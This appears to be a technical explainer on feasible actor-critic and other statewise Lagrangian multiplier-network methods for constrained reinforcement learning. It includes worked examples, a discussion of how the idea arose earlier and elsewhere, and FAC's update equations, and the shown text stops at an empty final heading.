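# Feasible actor-critic and statewise Lagrangian actor-critic algorithms

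## What goes wrong when one multiplier covers every state?

Feasible actor-critic (FAC) is an algorithm for safe reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning that trains a controller by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can while keeping some measure of harm under a limit. Ma, Guan and colleagues proposed it in *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) and tested it on simulated walking robots and simulated agents that steer around obstacles. Algorithms of this kind often balance reward against harm with a Lagrange multiplier, the weight given to each unit of harm. Most of them use one multiplier for the whole task. FAC trains an extra neural network that takes the current situation as input and outputs a multiplier for that situation. Later algorithms do the same with different update rules, and the family is called "statewise Lagrangian actor-critic".

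The argument for the extra network is that a single multiplier can hold the average harm to a limit without controlling how that harm is distributed across states.

### Reward, cost and the cost limit

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the standard setting. At each time step, an agent observes a state s, its policy π maps that state to an action a, and the environment returns a reward r and a new state. For a car approaching an obstacle, the state might be the distance and the speed, and the action the braking force. The goal is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. Most algorithms discount that sum by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, with γ a little below 1 (0.99 is common). The discounted sum is the return, and the value function v(s) is the expected return when the agent starts in s and follows π. States, actions, transition probabilities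 and rewards together make up a Markov decision process.

A constrained Markov decision process adds a second signal, the cost c, and a cost limit d. Often c is simply 1 on an unsafe step and 0 otherwise. Write v_C(s) for the discounted future cost that the policy can expect from state s. The usual problem is then to

maximise J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ]  subject to  C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d.

The expectation in C(π) is taken over all randomness, including the initial state. So C(π) is the average of v_C(s) over the initial states, and the expectation constraint requires C(π) ≤ d. Ma and colleagues object that this allows any particular state to be unsafe as long as the others offset it. They replace it with a statewise constraint, v_C(s) ≤ d for each state s in a given set, which they define to contain the initial states from which the limit is achievable.

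The "statewise" constraint in FAC bounds the expected discounted total cost from each state. This is weaker than the constraint in the survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which uses the word for a hard limit on the cost of every step. In their obstacle tasks, Ma and colleagues set d = 10 with a discount factor of 0.99. They calculated this limit by allowing at most 10% unsafe steps: 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. A policy can meet it with ten unsafe steps in a row at the start and none afterwards, for a discounted cost of about 9.6. A policy that is safe for 230 steps and then unsafe forever also meets the limit from the first state, where its discounted cost is about 9.9. From step 230 its cost is 100, so it violates the constraint if the later states are also constrained. Because v_C(s) is an average over random outcomes, a starting state with a 10% chance that every step is unsafe,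 and no cost otherwise, has a value of exactly 10 and also meets the limit.

At d = 0 most of these distinctions disappear. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a cumulative limit of zero requires every cost to be zero. The expectation constraint is then as strict as the statewise one, because an average of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are, ignoring starts of probability zero. The two constraints differ when the limit is positive, or when costs can be negative, which lets very safe cases offset unsafe ones.

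### Dual ascent with a single multiplier

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that dynamic or linear programming can in principle solve the constrained problem if the model is known and there are few states and actions. For a robot with continuous sensor readings, the common tool is actor-critic learning. The actor is a neural network that represents the policy. The critic is a second network that predicts the return from taking a given action in a given state and following the policy afterwards. Training shifts the actor towards actions with high predicted returns and corrects the critic's predictions against what happens. Safe versions add a cost critic, which predicts discounted future cost in the same way.

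Many of these algorithms learn off-policy, reusing experience from older versions of the policy. They store transitions (state, action, reward, cost, next state) in a replay buffer and train on random batches from it. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) contrasts this with on-policy methods, which empty their temporary buffer after every policy update. A replay buffer discards old transitions only when it is full.

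The Lagrangian folds the constraint into the objective:

L(π, λ) = −J(π) + λ (C(π) − d),  with λ ≥ 0.

For a fixed multiplier λ, minimising L over policies is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which each unit of cost takes λ off the reward. What remains is to find the right λ, and dual ascent does this by trial:

λ ← max(0, λ + α (C(π) − d)),

where α is a step size. If the policy overspends, the price rises. If there is slack, the price falls, though never below zero. *SGPC* (2026) gives the recipe in its current form: train a reward critic and a cost critic, then alternate between updating the policy, on states from the buffer, and updating the multiplier. One can attach this to almost any unconstrained learner, the base algorithm. Soft actor-critic (SAC) becomes SAC-Lag, proximal policy optimization (PPO) becomes PPO-Lag, and so on.

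In this alternation, the multiplier lags behind the policy's actual behaviour, so training swings between too little penalty and too much, as Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists sensitivity to the step size as another weakness. Both make the solution harder to reach. A more basic complaint concerns the solution itself, as a very small example shows.

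### Two initial states

Suppose an episode lasts one step and begins in state A or state B with equal probability. The agent observes the state and picks a number x ≥ 0. This incurs a cost of x and gives a reward of 20x − x²/2 in A or 12x − x²/2 in B, so any positive x gives a higher reward in A. The cost limit is d = 10.

With no constraint, the best actions are x = 20 in A and x = 12 in B, for a mean cost of 16. A single multiplier λ adds a penalty of λ per unit of cost in both states. In A the agent then maximises 20x − x²/2 − λx, and setting the derivative 20 − x − λ to zero gives x = 20 − λ. In B the same step gives x = 12 − λ. The mean cost is therefore 16 − λ, which meets the limit when λ = 6.

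Dual ascent finds this value if the step size is small enough. Starting from λ = 0 with α = 0.5, the excess cost is 6, so λ moves to 3, then to 4.5, then to 5.25, and converges to 6. With α = 2, λ oscillates instead. The first step overshoots to 12, where the mean cost is only 4, so the next step returns λ to 0 and the cycle repeats forever.

At λ = 6 the agent chooses x = 14 in A and x = 6 in B. The mean cost is 10, which meets the limit, but every episode that starts in A has a cost of 14, four above the limit.

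| Multiplier | Cost in A | Cost in B | Mean cost | Reward in A | Reward in B | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no constraint) | 20 | 12 | 16 | 200 | 72 | 136 |
| 6 in both states | 14 | 6 | 10 | 182 | 54 | 118 |
| 10 in both states | 10 | 2 | 6 | 150 | 22 | 86 |
| 10 in A, 2 in B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 150 | 70 | 110 |

At λ = 6, the last unit of cost yields 6 units of reward in either state. This is the correct solution if the limit is a pooled budget, such as total fuel or total wear on a fleet, but it is wrong if the limit is meant to protect whoever starts in A.

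Separate multipliers do protect them. With a multiplier of 10 in A and 2 in B, the agent picks x = 10 in both states, and the mean reward is 110, which is 8 less than with the single multiplier. The best mean reward under the statewise constraint can never exceed the best under the expectation constraint, because every policy that stays within the limit in both states also stays within it on average, and the expectation constraint allows other policies too.

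Raising the single multiplier to λ = 10 brings x in A down to 10, but it also lowers x in B to 2, far below what the limit allows there, and the mean reward drops to 86. Zhang and colleagues argue more generally that a uniform penalty tends to leave the policy too cautious in safe regions and still unsafe in hazardous ones. The row for λ = 6 shows both faults, with x over the limit by 4 in A and under it by 4 in B.

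The same averaging problem arises in language model training. *Safe RLHF* (2023) starts from the requirement that every response to a prompt be safe, but because this is hard to guarantee, it constrains expected cost instead, using a Lagrangian. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the consequence "safety compensation". In their example, the response to one prompt has cost −10 and the response to another has cost 5, where any cost above zero is unsafe. The mean is −2.5, so the model satisfies the constraint even though the second response is unsafe. They also fine-tuned a model whose mean cost was already below the threshold, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the expected-cost constraint did not make it safer.

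Their remedy keeps a single multiplier but clips negative costs to zero before averaging, so a safe response can't offset an unsafe one. The same change works for A and B. Suppose λ penalizes only the part of x above 10, and λ is at least 10. In both states, each unit above 10 then adds less reward than penalty, while units up to 10 carry no penalty. The agent picks x = 10 in both states and earns 110, the same as with two multipliers. The problem therefore comes from combining one multiplier with a constraint that lets slack in one state offset excess in another. Separate multipliers avoid it, and so does clipping, at least in a toy problem with exact costs.

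There is also some practical evidence that a single multiplier can be enough. The multiplier in *EigenSafe* (2025) should in theory depend on both state and action, but the implementation uses a positive scalar. The scalar grew large enough during training to enforce the constraint, and *EigenSafe* describes a more expressive multiplier as not critical. This is compatible with the table. A multiplier that is too high does damage in B because every increase in reward there also increases cost. Where a range of good actions has zero cost, a multiplier that is too high is harmless, so one high enough for the worst state will suit the rest. How much a task resembles B is an empirical matter, and it probably varies a lot between benchmarks.

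### What the separate multipliers indicate

In each state, the multiplier equals the rate at which reward would increase as the cost limit is raised: 20 − 10 = 10 in A and 12 − 10 = 2 in B. In a third state with reward 8x − x²/2, the best action is x = 8 with or without the limit, so the limit does not bind and dual ascent reduces the multiplier to zero.

This pattern is called complementary slackness. At the optimum, a state's multiplier is zero if its cost is below the limit, and can be positive only if its cost is exactly at the limit. The multiplier can also be zero at the limit, if the unconstrained optimum happens to fall there. Ma and colleagues state the condition for every feasible initial state, assuming for simplicity that the Lagrangian problem and the original one have the same optimum.

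Suppose that every available action in some state leads to a cost of at least 12. With a limit of 10, the excess is at least 2 at every update, so dual ascent raises that state's multiplier without bound. Ma and colleagues use the multipliers to classify states. A multiplier of zero marks a state comfortably within the limit, a finite positive one marks a state at the limit, and one that keeps growing marks a state from which no policy can meet the limit. With a single multiplier, the infeasible state could instead tighten the limit in B without making anyone safer. If half of all episodes began in the infeasible state and the other half in B, the cost in B would have to stay at 8 or below to keep the average at 10.

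### Feasible and infeasible states

Such infeasible states are common in physical tasks. A state is feasible if at least one policy meets the cost limit from it, and infeasible if none does. Ma and colleagues illustrate the difference with emergency braking. A car approaches a fixed obstacle and can slow down by at most 5 m/s². From speed v it needs v²/(2 · 5) metres to stop, which is 40 m at 20 m/s and 10 m at 10 m/s. If a collision is the only cost and the limit is zero, the feasible states are the pairs of distance and speed that leave the car enough room to stop.

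A car 30 m from an obstacle and moving at 20 m/s has incurred no cost yet, but even under full braking it will hit the obstacle at 10 m/s. Its state is already infeasible, and training cannot change that because the boundary of the feasible region depends on the brakes, not the policy. With brakes twice as strong, the value Yang and colleagues use in their version of the task, the car could stop in 20 m and the same state would be feasible.

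Each policy has its own, smaller safe region. A policy that never brakes harder than 4 m/s² needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s, so it crashes if it has only 45 m. That state is feasible because a better policy would stop in time, and it is the kind of state that a statewise method should make safe. No policy can stop within 30 m, so a constraint requiring safety from there could not be satisfied. Ma and colleagues therefore impose their constraint only on feasible initial states.

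They also used the braking task to show the effect of averaging. They trained a car with a basic policy-gradient method and an expectation-based Lagrangian, drawing every starting point from the feasible region. Then they ran the trained policy from about 10,000 starting points, spaced 0.1 apart in distance and speed, and recorded which runs ended in a collision. The resulting safe region matched the true one poorly. Infeasible starts can't explain the mismatch, because training included none. The constraint concerned the distance to the obstacle over ten predicted steps. This quantity can be large and positive for an easy start, so easy starts can offset crashes in the average. Still, this is one run of a simple learner, and a weak learner may also miss the boundary for reasons unrelated to the constraint.

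Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, trained several algorithms on emergency braking for 1,600 updates each and tested them from the same 15 initial states. PPO-Lag, the single-multiplier method, violated the stopping condition from at least one of these states, as did two other methods that constrain expected cost. A fourth such method, constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits how far the policy may move at each update, was safe from all 15. But its driving cost averaged 39% above the optimum, against about 1% for the method that Hao and colleagues propose. A policy trained under an expectation constraint therefore doesn't have to fail somewhere, but in this test such policies either did so or performed far worse than the optimum, much like the rows for λ = 6 and λ = 10 in the table.

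### From separate multipliers to a network

Two initial states need only two multipliers. Even the braking task has infinitely many states, because distance and speed vary continuously, and each state has its own constraint and multiplier. One could lay a grid over the states and store a multiplier for each point. The test grid of Ma and colleagues had 100 points along each of two dimensions, which is manageable, but a robot with twenty sensor readings and only ten grid points for each would need 10²⁰ entries. Training would visit almost none of them, and updating one entry would not change its neighbour a tenth of a metre away.

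A multiplier network gets around this. It is a function λ(s) with adjustable weights that takes any state and outputs a non-negative price on cost, and what it learns in one state carries over to similar ones. Ma and colleagues put it into what they call the statewise Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = E[−v(s) + λ(s) (v_C(s) − d)],

where the average runs over initial states s. The policy lowers this quantity and the multiplier network raises it, through losses that FAC estimates from its critics and replay buffer.

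If the multiplier network outputs the same number λ in every state, λ can be taken outside the average over states. The mean of v_C(s) − d is C(π) − d, so the penalty term becomes λ (C(π) − d) and the full expression is the ordinary Lagrangian. The single-multiplier method is therefore a special case of the multiplier network, one with constant output, and a fair experiment could in principle change only that restriction.

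The equivalence also shows that the network helps only if it gives different outputs in states whose constraints require different multipliers. Carrying over what it learns between similar states makes the network practical, but can also blur these differences. Zhang and colleagues report that a network may wrongly penalise safe states close to hazards. A network too smooth to separate A and B would settle near 6 for both, and the cost in A would return to 14.

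## Where did the idea of learning a multiplier for each state come from?

Two years before FAC, Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues at DeepMind trained a neural network to output a Lagrange multiplier for each state. They wanted robots to move smoothly and save power, as they describe in *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019). A learned controller rewarded only for its task tends to switch its motors rapidly between extremes, which wastes energy and wears out the hardware. Engineers call this bang-bang control. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for effort, scaled by a fixed coefficient α, from the reward, but finding an α that gives the desired behaviour can take many attempts.

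Bohez and colleagues specified how well the robot must do its task and minimised effort subject to that requirement. Their constraint is therefore on reward and their objective is cost, the reverse of FAC.

### A minimum reward from every visited state

The requirement is first set as a minimum reward per step, r̄. Earning r̄ at every step forever gives a discounted value of V̄ = r̄/(1 − γ), which is used as the lower bound. For example, if the reward is forward speed, the minimum is 0.5 m/s and γ is 0.99, then V̄ = 50.

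One could require the bound only on average, with a single multiplier, as Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2019) do for a cost constraint in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*. A walking robot could then alternate between too slow and too fast. To prevent this, Bohez and colleagues impose the bound at every state the policy visits, and give each state its own multiplier:

max over π of E_s [ min over λ(s) ≥ 0 of E_a [ λ(s) (Q_r(s, a) − V̄) − Q_c(s, a) ] ].

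Here Q_r and Q_c are the discounted future reward and cost of taking action a in state s and then following the policy. The inner minimisation has the same role as dual ascent, except that here a high λ(s) puts more weight on reward and a low one shifts the policy towards saving effort.

This is FAC's statewise Lagrangian with different signs, except that it averages over different states. The two expressions match term by term if the cost is negative reward, the reward is negative effort and the cost limit d is −V̄.

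Bohez and colleagues describe the constraint as "per-step", but it bounds discounted future reward, so it is looser than a minimum speed at every step. A robot that alternated at every step between standing still and moving at 1.01 m/s would satisfy the constraint in every state, with a value of about 50.2 from the standing state and 50.8 from the moving one. No real robot could move like that, but the example shows that the constraint can allow rapid fluctuations in speed. Their walking robot acts 100 times a second, so a discount factor of 0.99 averages speed over roughly one second.

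### One critic with three outputs

Bohez and colleagues assume that nearby states need similar multipliers, so a network can predict them. They use a single critic network with shared layers that outputs Q_r, Q_c and λ(s). FAC has a separate network for the multiplier.

In each iteration of the pseudocode in the paper's appendix, the agent acts, stores the transition in a replay buffer and samples a batch. One gradient step then updates all three outputs of the critic. It trains the two value outputs on prediction errors and the multiplier output to minimise the batch average of λ(s) (Q_r(s, a) − V̄), with Q_r held constant. If Q_r is below V̄, the bracket is negative, so a larger λ(s) lowers the loss. A coefficient β weights this loss relative to the prediction errors and ranges from 1 in the simplest tasks to 0.0001 on a real robot arm.

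The last step improves the policy with maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO). For each state in the batch, MPO samples actions from the policy, gives higher weights to those with higher estimated values, and fits a new policy to the weighted actions while limiting how much it differs from the old one. Bohez and colleagues note that other value-based learners would also work.

Two further devices keep training stable. The first is an exponential, λ = exp(λ′), which makes the multiplier positive for any real number λ′. The second divides the objective by λ + 1:

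[λ (Q_r − V̄) − Q_c] / (λ + 1).

This is a weighted average (a convex combination) of the reward slack and the negative cost, with weights λ/(λ + 1) and 1/(λ + 1). Early in training the robot is far below the minimum reward, so λ can become very large, and the undivided objective grows in magnitude with it. Suppose an action falls 5 short of V̄ and has a future cost of 100. At λ = 1,000 the undivided objective is −5,100, but the weighted average is only about −5.1. The division keeps states with high multipliers from dominating the average over states. It doesn't change which action is best in a state, because λ + 1 is the same for every action there. Bohez and colleagues also confine λ′ to a fixed range and start it at the top, so training begins with almost all the weight on the constraint.

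The pseudocode keeps the multiplier non-negative by clipping it, as max(0, λ(s)), whereas the main text uses an exponential. The difference could matter in practice. An exponential never reaches zero, but its gradient shrinks along with it, so a very small multiplier recovers slowly when its state falls below the bound. Clipping allows a multiplier of exactly zero, but the gradient vanishes where the network's raw output is negative, and then only updates from other states can make the multiplier positive again.

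### One multiplier against many on a simulated robot

Bohez and colleagues compared a single multiplier with a separate multiplier for each state, λ(s), on a simulated Minitaur, a four-legged robot with two motors per leg. The reward was forward speed, and the cost was the motors' power use plus a penalty when a leg hit the body. They added rough terrain, sensor noise, a 20 ms delay and random pushes to make the simulation realistic. They also gave the networks a memory because the robot could not see the ground.

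Both versions had to reach 0.5 m/s and began by learning to walk fast enough, using a lot of power. With a single multiplier, the robot then swung between walking too slowly with little power and too fast with a lot, but it eventually converged. With a multiplier for each state, λ(s), it stayed closer to the target and used slightly less power, and the multipliers were generally lower.

This is the paper's only experiment comparing one multiplier with many, and it mainly concerns stability during training. The plots show reward, penalty and multipliers, but not the share of states below the bound, which a statewise constraint is meant to reduce. The cause of the swings is also uncertain. A single multiplier changes the policy in every state at once, so an overshoot affects the whole gait, whereas separate multipliers need not all overshoot together. But step size also matters, as it did in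 the example with states A and B.

### Learned multipliers against fixed penalties

Bohez and colleagues also trained the Minitaur with four fixed values of the penalty α at each of five target speeds, capping the reward at the target so that walking faster earned nothing extra. With α = 0.003, the robot stood still at every target. With α = 0.0001, it overshot the target by 0.1 to 0.32 m/s and used the most power. The best fixed value was α = 0.001, since no other had a lower speed error at any target. The table compares its results with those of the learned multiplier, averaged over four training runs with 100 test episodes each.

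| Target speed (m/s) | Speed error, α = 0.001 (m/s) | Penalty, α = 0.001 (W) | Speed error, learned (m/s) | Penalty, learned (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.01 | 104 | +0.01 | 127 |
| 0.2 | −0.01 | 210 | +0.03 | 107 |
| 0.3 | +0.06 | 155 | +0.04 | 90 |
| 0.4 | +0.06 | 196 | +0.05 | 133 |
| 0.5 | +0.13 | 251 | +0.05 | 143 |

The learned multiplier exceeded the minimum speed at every target, by at most 0.05 m/s. At targets of 0.2 m/s and above, it used about a third to a half less power than the fixed penalty. At 0.1 m/s the fixed penalty used less power but fell slightly short of the target. *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) makes the same case for deep learning in general, with an example in which none of the penalty coefficients tried gives the target value of 70%.

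These results favour learning the weight over fixing it in advance. They provide little evidence about whether the weight should vary by state, because the comparison doesn't include one learned multiplier shared by all states. The simpler benchmarks have the same limitation. On a simulated humanoid that had to stand up, the constrained method cut the control penalty by 80% relative to the benchmark's built-in penalty, with almost the same reward. When the humanoid had to walk, the penalty fell by 27%, but the average reward also fell, from 0.96 to 0.87. Bohez and colleagues expected some loss, because a slower walk takes less effort and the agent gains nothing by exceeding the required reward of 0.9.

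They also trained one policy for a range of speeds by adding the target speed as an input to both the policy and the critic. At 0.5 m/s, this policy overshot by 0.05 m/s, the same as the specialised policy, but its penalty was 361 W instead of 143 W. At a target of 0.6 m/s, which was outside its training range, it fell 0.04 m/s short with a penalty of 774 W. The policy changed speed mostly by changing stride length, and longer strides made the legs collide.

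### A real robot arm

The last experiment used a real Sawyer arm holding a 5 cm cube. The objective was to move the cube close to a random target point, and the constraint required the cube to be visible to a camera 95% of the time. There were obstacles in front of the camera, and the policy did not receive the camera image, so it had to learn by trial and error where the obstacles hid the cube.

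Training improved only visibility until the arm met the 95% bound, after about 200 steps. Reaching then improved, levelling off after about 2,500 steps. By then the average weight had shifted from visibility alone to about 20% visibility and 80% reaching, which corresponds to a multiplier of 0.25. The trained arm followed the outline of an obstacle and turned its wrist to keep the cube facing the camera. This shows that the method can run on hardware, but Bohez and colleagues did not test a single multiplier on the arm.

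### Multiplier networks outside reinforcement learning

A similar idea appeared a year later in work on fairness. In *Approximate Heavily-Constrained Learning with Lagrange Multiplier Models*, Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues (2020) wanted classifiers to satisfy hundreds of constraints, one for each combination of demographic groups. They also wanted search rankings to satisfy a constraint for each query. If the queries arrive in a stream, each query's multiplier gets only one update and has almost no effect. So they described each constraint by a list of features and trained a model to map those features to a multiplier.

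According to their analysis, if that model is so simple that a set of constraints must share one multiplier, training enforces only the average of those constraints. If the constraints are split into two sets, each with its own multiplier, training enforces two averages. With a more flexible model, training can enforce more constraints separately.

Narasimhan and colleagues tested this on a classifier that predicted which US communities had high crime rates, with error-rate constraints on 535 overlapping groups. They measured the constraint violation at the 95th percentile, where negative values mean the constraint holds. On the training data, it was 0.03 with one common multiplier and −0.02 with multipliers from a three-layer network. On new data, the figures were 0.11 and 0.05, so neither approach met the constraint. The classifier trained with the network also had a higher overall error,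 at 21% against 17%.

In the reviews NeurIPS published with the paper (2020), one referee objected that the method starts with a problem that has a constraint at every point but solves a different one that pools the constraints. The objection applies to any multiplier network of limited flexibility, including those in reinforcement learning.

Later work applies similar multipliers to other problems. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) defines the multiplier as a non-negative function of each data sample, including its label. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon, 2026) tests a multiplier network with an added quadratic penalty on models of option prices, where any violation implies a risk-free profit. The multiplier network violated the constraints at about 0.12% of points on the training surfaces, compared with 0.06% for a plain penalty, but it fitted the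 data better. The paper attributes the violations to the multiplier dropping to zero wherever the constraint holds, so nothing stops the data-fitting term from pushing the model back into violation.

### Was feasible actor-critic the first?

Ma and colleagues call FAC "the first model-free constrained RL method that considers statewise safety", meaning the learner needs no model of the environment's dynamics. They cite earlier methods that correct unsafe actions one state at a time, but exclude them because those methods need a prior model. They cite neither Bohez and colleagues nor Narasimhan and colleagues, and Narasimhan and colleagues do not cite Bohez and colleagues, so the idea may well have arisen independently three times.

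The statement is wrong if it refers to the technique. The 2019 method is model-free, constrains a value function at each state, and uses a neural network to learn the multipliers from replayed experience. Ma and colleagues also say that earlier methods avoided statewise constraints because nobody can sum over infinitely many states. Bohez and colleagues had already solved that problem by averaging over the states the policy visits.

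The claim holds only if "safety" means a limit on harm and the constraint applies specifically to feasible initial states. If the claim is read more loosely, it has other rivals, such as *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2021), which trains a cautious estimate of how safe each state is and uses it to guide exploration and constrain the policy.

FAC added three things. One was to use a cost limit as a safety constraint, with the limit derived from a tolerated rate of unsafe steps. This was more a new application than new mathematics, since Bohez and colleagues had noted that their theory also covers limits on cost.

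FAC's division of states into feasible and infeasible ones is more original. The DeepMind team had noticed that no policy can get as much reward from a pendulum that is still swinging up as from one already balanced. They suggested lowering the bound in such states, which requires knowing in advance which states these are and what is achievable in them. Ma and colleagues instead exempt such states from the constraint.

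The third addition is using the trained multipliers to identify infeasible states. Bohez and colleagues used λ(s) only to balance reward against cost. Their multiplier would also have been hard to use for this, because they capped it and started it at the cap. A high value could mean that no policy meets the bound from that state, or just that training had barely reached that state.

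## How does feasible actor-critic update its networks?

FAC is soft actor-critic (SAC) with two networks added, a cost critic and a multiplier network. SAC itself has a policy, two reward critics and a "temperature", a number that sets how strongly training favours random behaviour. Ma and colleagues train all of these from one replay buffer B, in this order:

```
repeat:
  for each environment step:
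    sample action a from the policy; observe r, c and next state s'
    store (s, a, r, c, s') in the buffer B
  for each gradient step k:
    draw a batch from B
    update both reward critics (weights φ₁, φ₂)
    update the cost critic (weights φ_C)
    if k is a multiple of m_π:
      θ ← θ − β_π ∇J_π(θ)      policy
      α ← α − β_α ∇J(α)        temperature
    if k is a multiple of m_λ:
      ξ ← ξ + β_λ ∇J_λ(ξ)      multiplier network
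    move the target networks slightly towards the current ones
```

Each β is a learning rate, and m_π and m_λ are the intervals between updates. The minus signs indicate gradient descent on a loss. The multiplier network's update has a plus sign because it performs gradient ascent on the objective that the policy minimizes.

The buffer holds 500,000 transitions, each batch contains 256 of them, and each network has two hidden layers of 256 units. Ma and colleagues ran collection and learning in parallel, with four processes gathering data, four managing buffers and four computing gradients.

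### The critics

For each stored transition, FAC samples a next action a′ from the current policy at s′. The reward critics then minimise SAC's usual squared prediction error:

J(φᵢ) = E[½ (Qᵢ(s, a) − y)²],  with y = r + γ (min(Q̄₁, Q̄₂)(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′)).

The bars mark target networks, copies that change slowly so that the critics are not trained toward their own latest predictions. Taking the smaller prediction helps keep the policy from favoring actions whose values are overestimated. The last term is a bonus for randomness, scaled by the temperature α, that is larger when the sampled action was less likely.

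The cost critic has the same form without the bonus or the minimum:

J(φ_C) = E[½ (Q_C(s, a) − (c + γ_C Q̄_C(s′, a′)))²].

Here γ_C is the discount factor for cost, set to 0.99 like the one for reward. Suppose a step was unsafe, so c = 1, and the target network predicts a cost of 12 from the next state. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 12 = 12.88. If the critic predicts 10, it is 2.88 too low, so the update raises its prediction. The gradient in the paper evaluates the target network at (s, a) instead of (s′, a′), which contradicts the loss and looks like a typo.

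The text and the update line describe a single cost critic, although the pseudocode's last line lists target copies for two. With a single critic, a policy can exploit an underestimated cost just as it can exploit an overestimated reward. Zhang and colleagues address this in their later algorithm by training two cost critics and using the larger prediction.

### The policy and the temperature

The policy minimises

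J_π(θ) = E[α log π(a|s) − Q(s, a) + λ(s) (Q_C(s, a) − d)],

where s comes from the buffer and a from the current policy. This is the statewise Lagrangian with the critics' predictions in place of the true values, an added bonus for randomness, and buffer states in place of initial states.

To differentiate this loss, FAC writes the action as a function a = f_θ(ε; s) of the state and some random noise ε. The gradient can then pass from the critics through the action to the policy's weights:

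∇_θ J_π = α ∇_θ log π(a|s) + [α ∇_a log π(a|s) − ∇_a Q(s, a) + λ(s) ∇_a Q_C(s, a)] ∇_θ f_θ(ε; s).

In the bracket, the reward term pushes the action towards higher predicted reward, and the cost term pushes it towards lower predicted cost with strength λ(s). The limit d does not appear because it does not depend on θ, so it influences the policy only through the multiplier. A policy whose cost is far below the limit is therefore still penalized for every unit of cost until λ(s) has fallen.

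Take a car close to an obstacle, with d = 10 and λ(s) = 0.5. Driving past quickly has a predicted reward of 44 and a predicted cost of 14. Slowing down has a reward of 40 and a cost of 9. Leaving out the bonus for randomness, the losses are

- driving past: −44 + 0.5 × (14 − 10) = −42
- slowing down: −40 + 0.5 × (9 − 10) = −40.5

Driving past has the lower loss, so the policy shifts towards it and exceeds the limit. The two actions have equal loss at λ(s) = 0.8, because driving past earns 4 more units of reward but incurs 5 more units of cost. Above 0.8, slowing down has the lower loss.

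The scale of the multiplier therefore depends on the scale of the reward. Ma and colleagues multiplied all rewards by 0.2 in the speed-limit tasks, so the tie there would come at a multiplier of 0.16.

The temperature update follows each policy update. Its loss is

J(α) = E[−α (log π(a|s) + H̄)],

where H̄ is a target for the policy's randomness (its entropy), set to minus the number of action dimensions. If the policy is more random than the target, α falls, and if it is less random, α rises. There is only one α for all states, so the bonus for randomness is weighted the same beside an obstacle as on open ground.

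### The multiplier network

Only one term of the policy's loss depends on the multiplier network, so its objective is

J_λ(ξ) = E[λ(s) (Q_C(s, a) − d)],

again with s from the buffer and a from the current policy. For one sampled state, the gradient is

(Q_C(s, a) − d) ∇_ξ λ(s).

The first factor is a single number, the predicted excess over the limit. The second lists, for each weight, how much λ(s) would change if that weight increased. An ascent step is therefore dual ascent applied to that state. The step does not use the reward. The multiplier stops rising only after the policy has changed and the cost critic's estimate reflects that change.

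We can follow one update by hand with a very small network. Let x measure how close the car is to the obstacle, from 0 (far away) to 1 (right beside it), and let the multiplier be λ(x) = wx + b, with w = 0.4 and b = 0.1. The multiplier is then 0.5 at the near state, x = 1, and 0.3 at a state farther back, x = 0.5. The learning rate is 0.01.

In the near state, the policy drives past, and the predicted cost is 14, which exceeds the limit by 4. Increasing w or b by one unit would raise λ(1) by one unit, so both gradients equal the excess of 4, and both weights increase by 0.04. The new multiplier is 0.44 + 0.14 = 0.58.

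If we instead start from the original weights and update only on the farther state, where the predicted cost is 6, the excess is −4. The gradient is −4 × 0.5 = −2 for w and −4 for b, so w falls to 0.38 and b to 0.06. The multiplier at that state drops from 0.3 to 0.25.

### How a violation spreads to nearby states

Each update also changed the multiplier in the other state. Raising w and b for the near state raised λ(0.5) from 0.3 to 0.36, although the farther state was not in the batch and was well under the limit. The update for the farther state lowered λ(1) from 0.5 to 0.44, although the near state was over the limit.

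For a small step on any network, an update on state s changes the multiplier in another state s′ by about

β_λ (Q_C(s, a) − d) ∇_ξ λ(s) · ∇_ξ λ(s′).

The dot product measures how much the two states depend on the same weights. It tends to be large for similar states, so errors at one state also spread to states like it.

| Update | λ in the near state | λ in the farther state |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.30 |
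| Near state only (cost 14) | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Farther state only (cost 6) | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Both states, averaged | 0.51 | 0.305 |
| Both states, multipliers stored separately | 0.52 | 0.28 |

The last two rows use the same data. With separately stored multipliers, the near one rises and the farther one falls, as dual ascent requires, but with shared weights both rise. The shared weights could produce exactly the values in the last row, with w = 0.48 and b = 0.04, but the gradient step moves them in a different direction. Zhang and colleagues point out that, for neural networks in general, gradient ascent on the weights is not the same as dual ascent on the multipliers. Their algorithm instead fits the network to target values by regression.

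Repeated updates make the side effect larger. Four updates on the near state alone raise its multiplier to 0.82, just past the point where slowing down becomes the better action. By then the farther state's multiplier has risen from 0.3 to 0.54, and the car may brake earlier than it needs to. An infeasible state would be worse, because its updates keep raising its neighbours' multipliers for as long as it appears in the batches.

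The opposite can happen later in training, as the policy gets safer and visits dangerous states less often. Most updates then come from states with slack, and Zhang and colleagues warn that these updates can erase a penalty that is still needed in a dangerous state, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A large replay buffer should delay the forgetting, because it keeps old dangerous transitions for a while, but it does not prevent it.

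### What keeps the multiplier from going negative?

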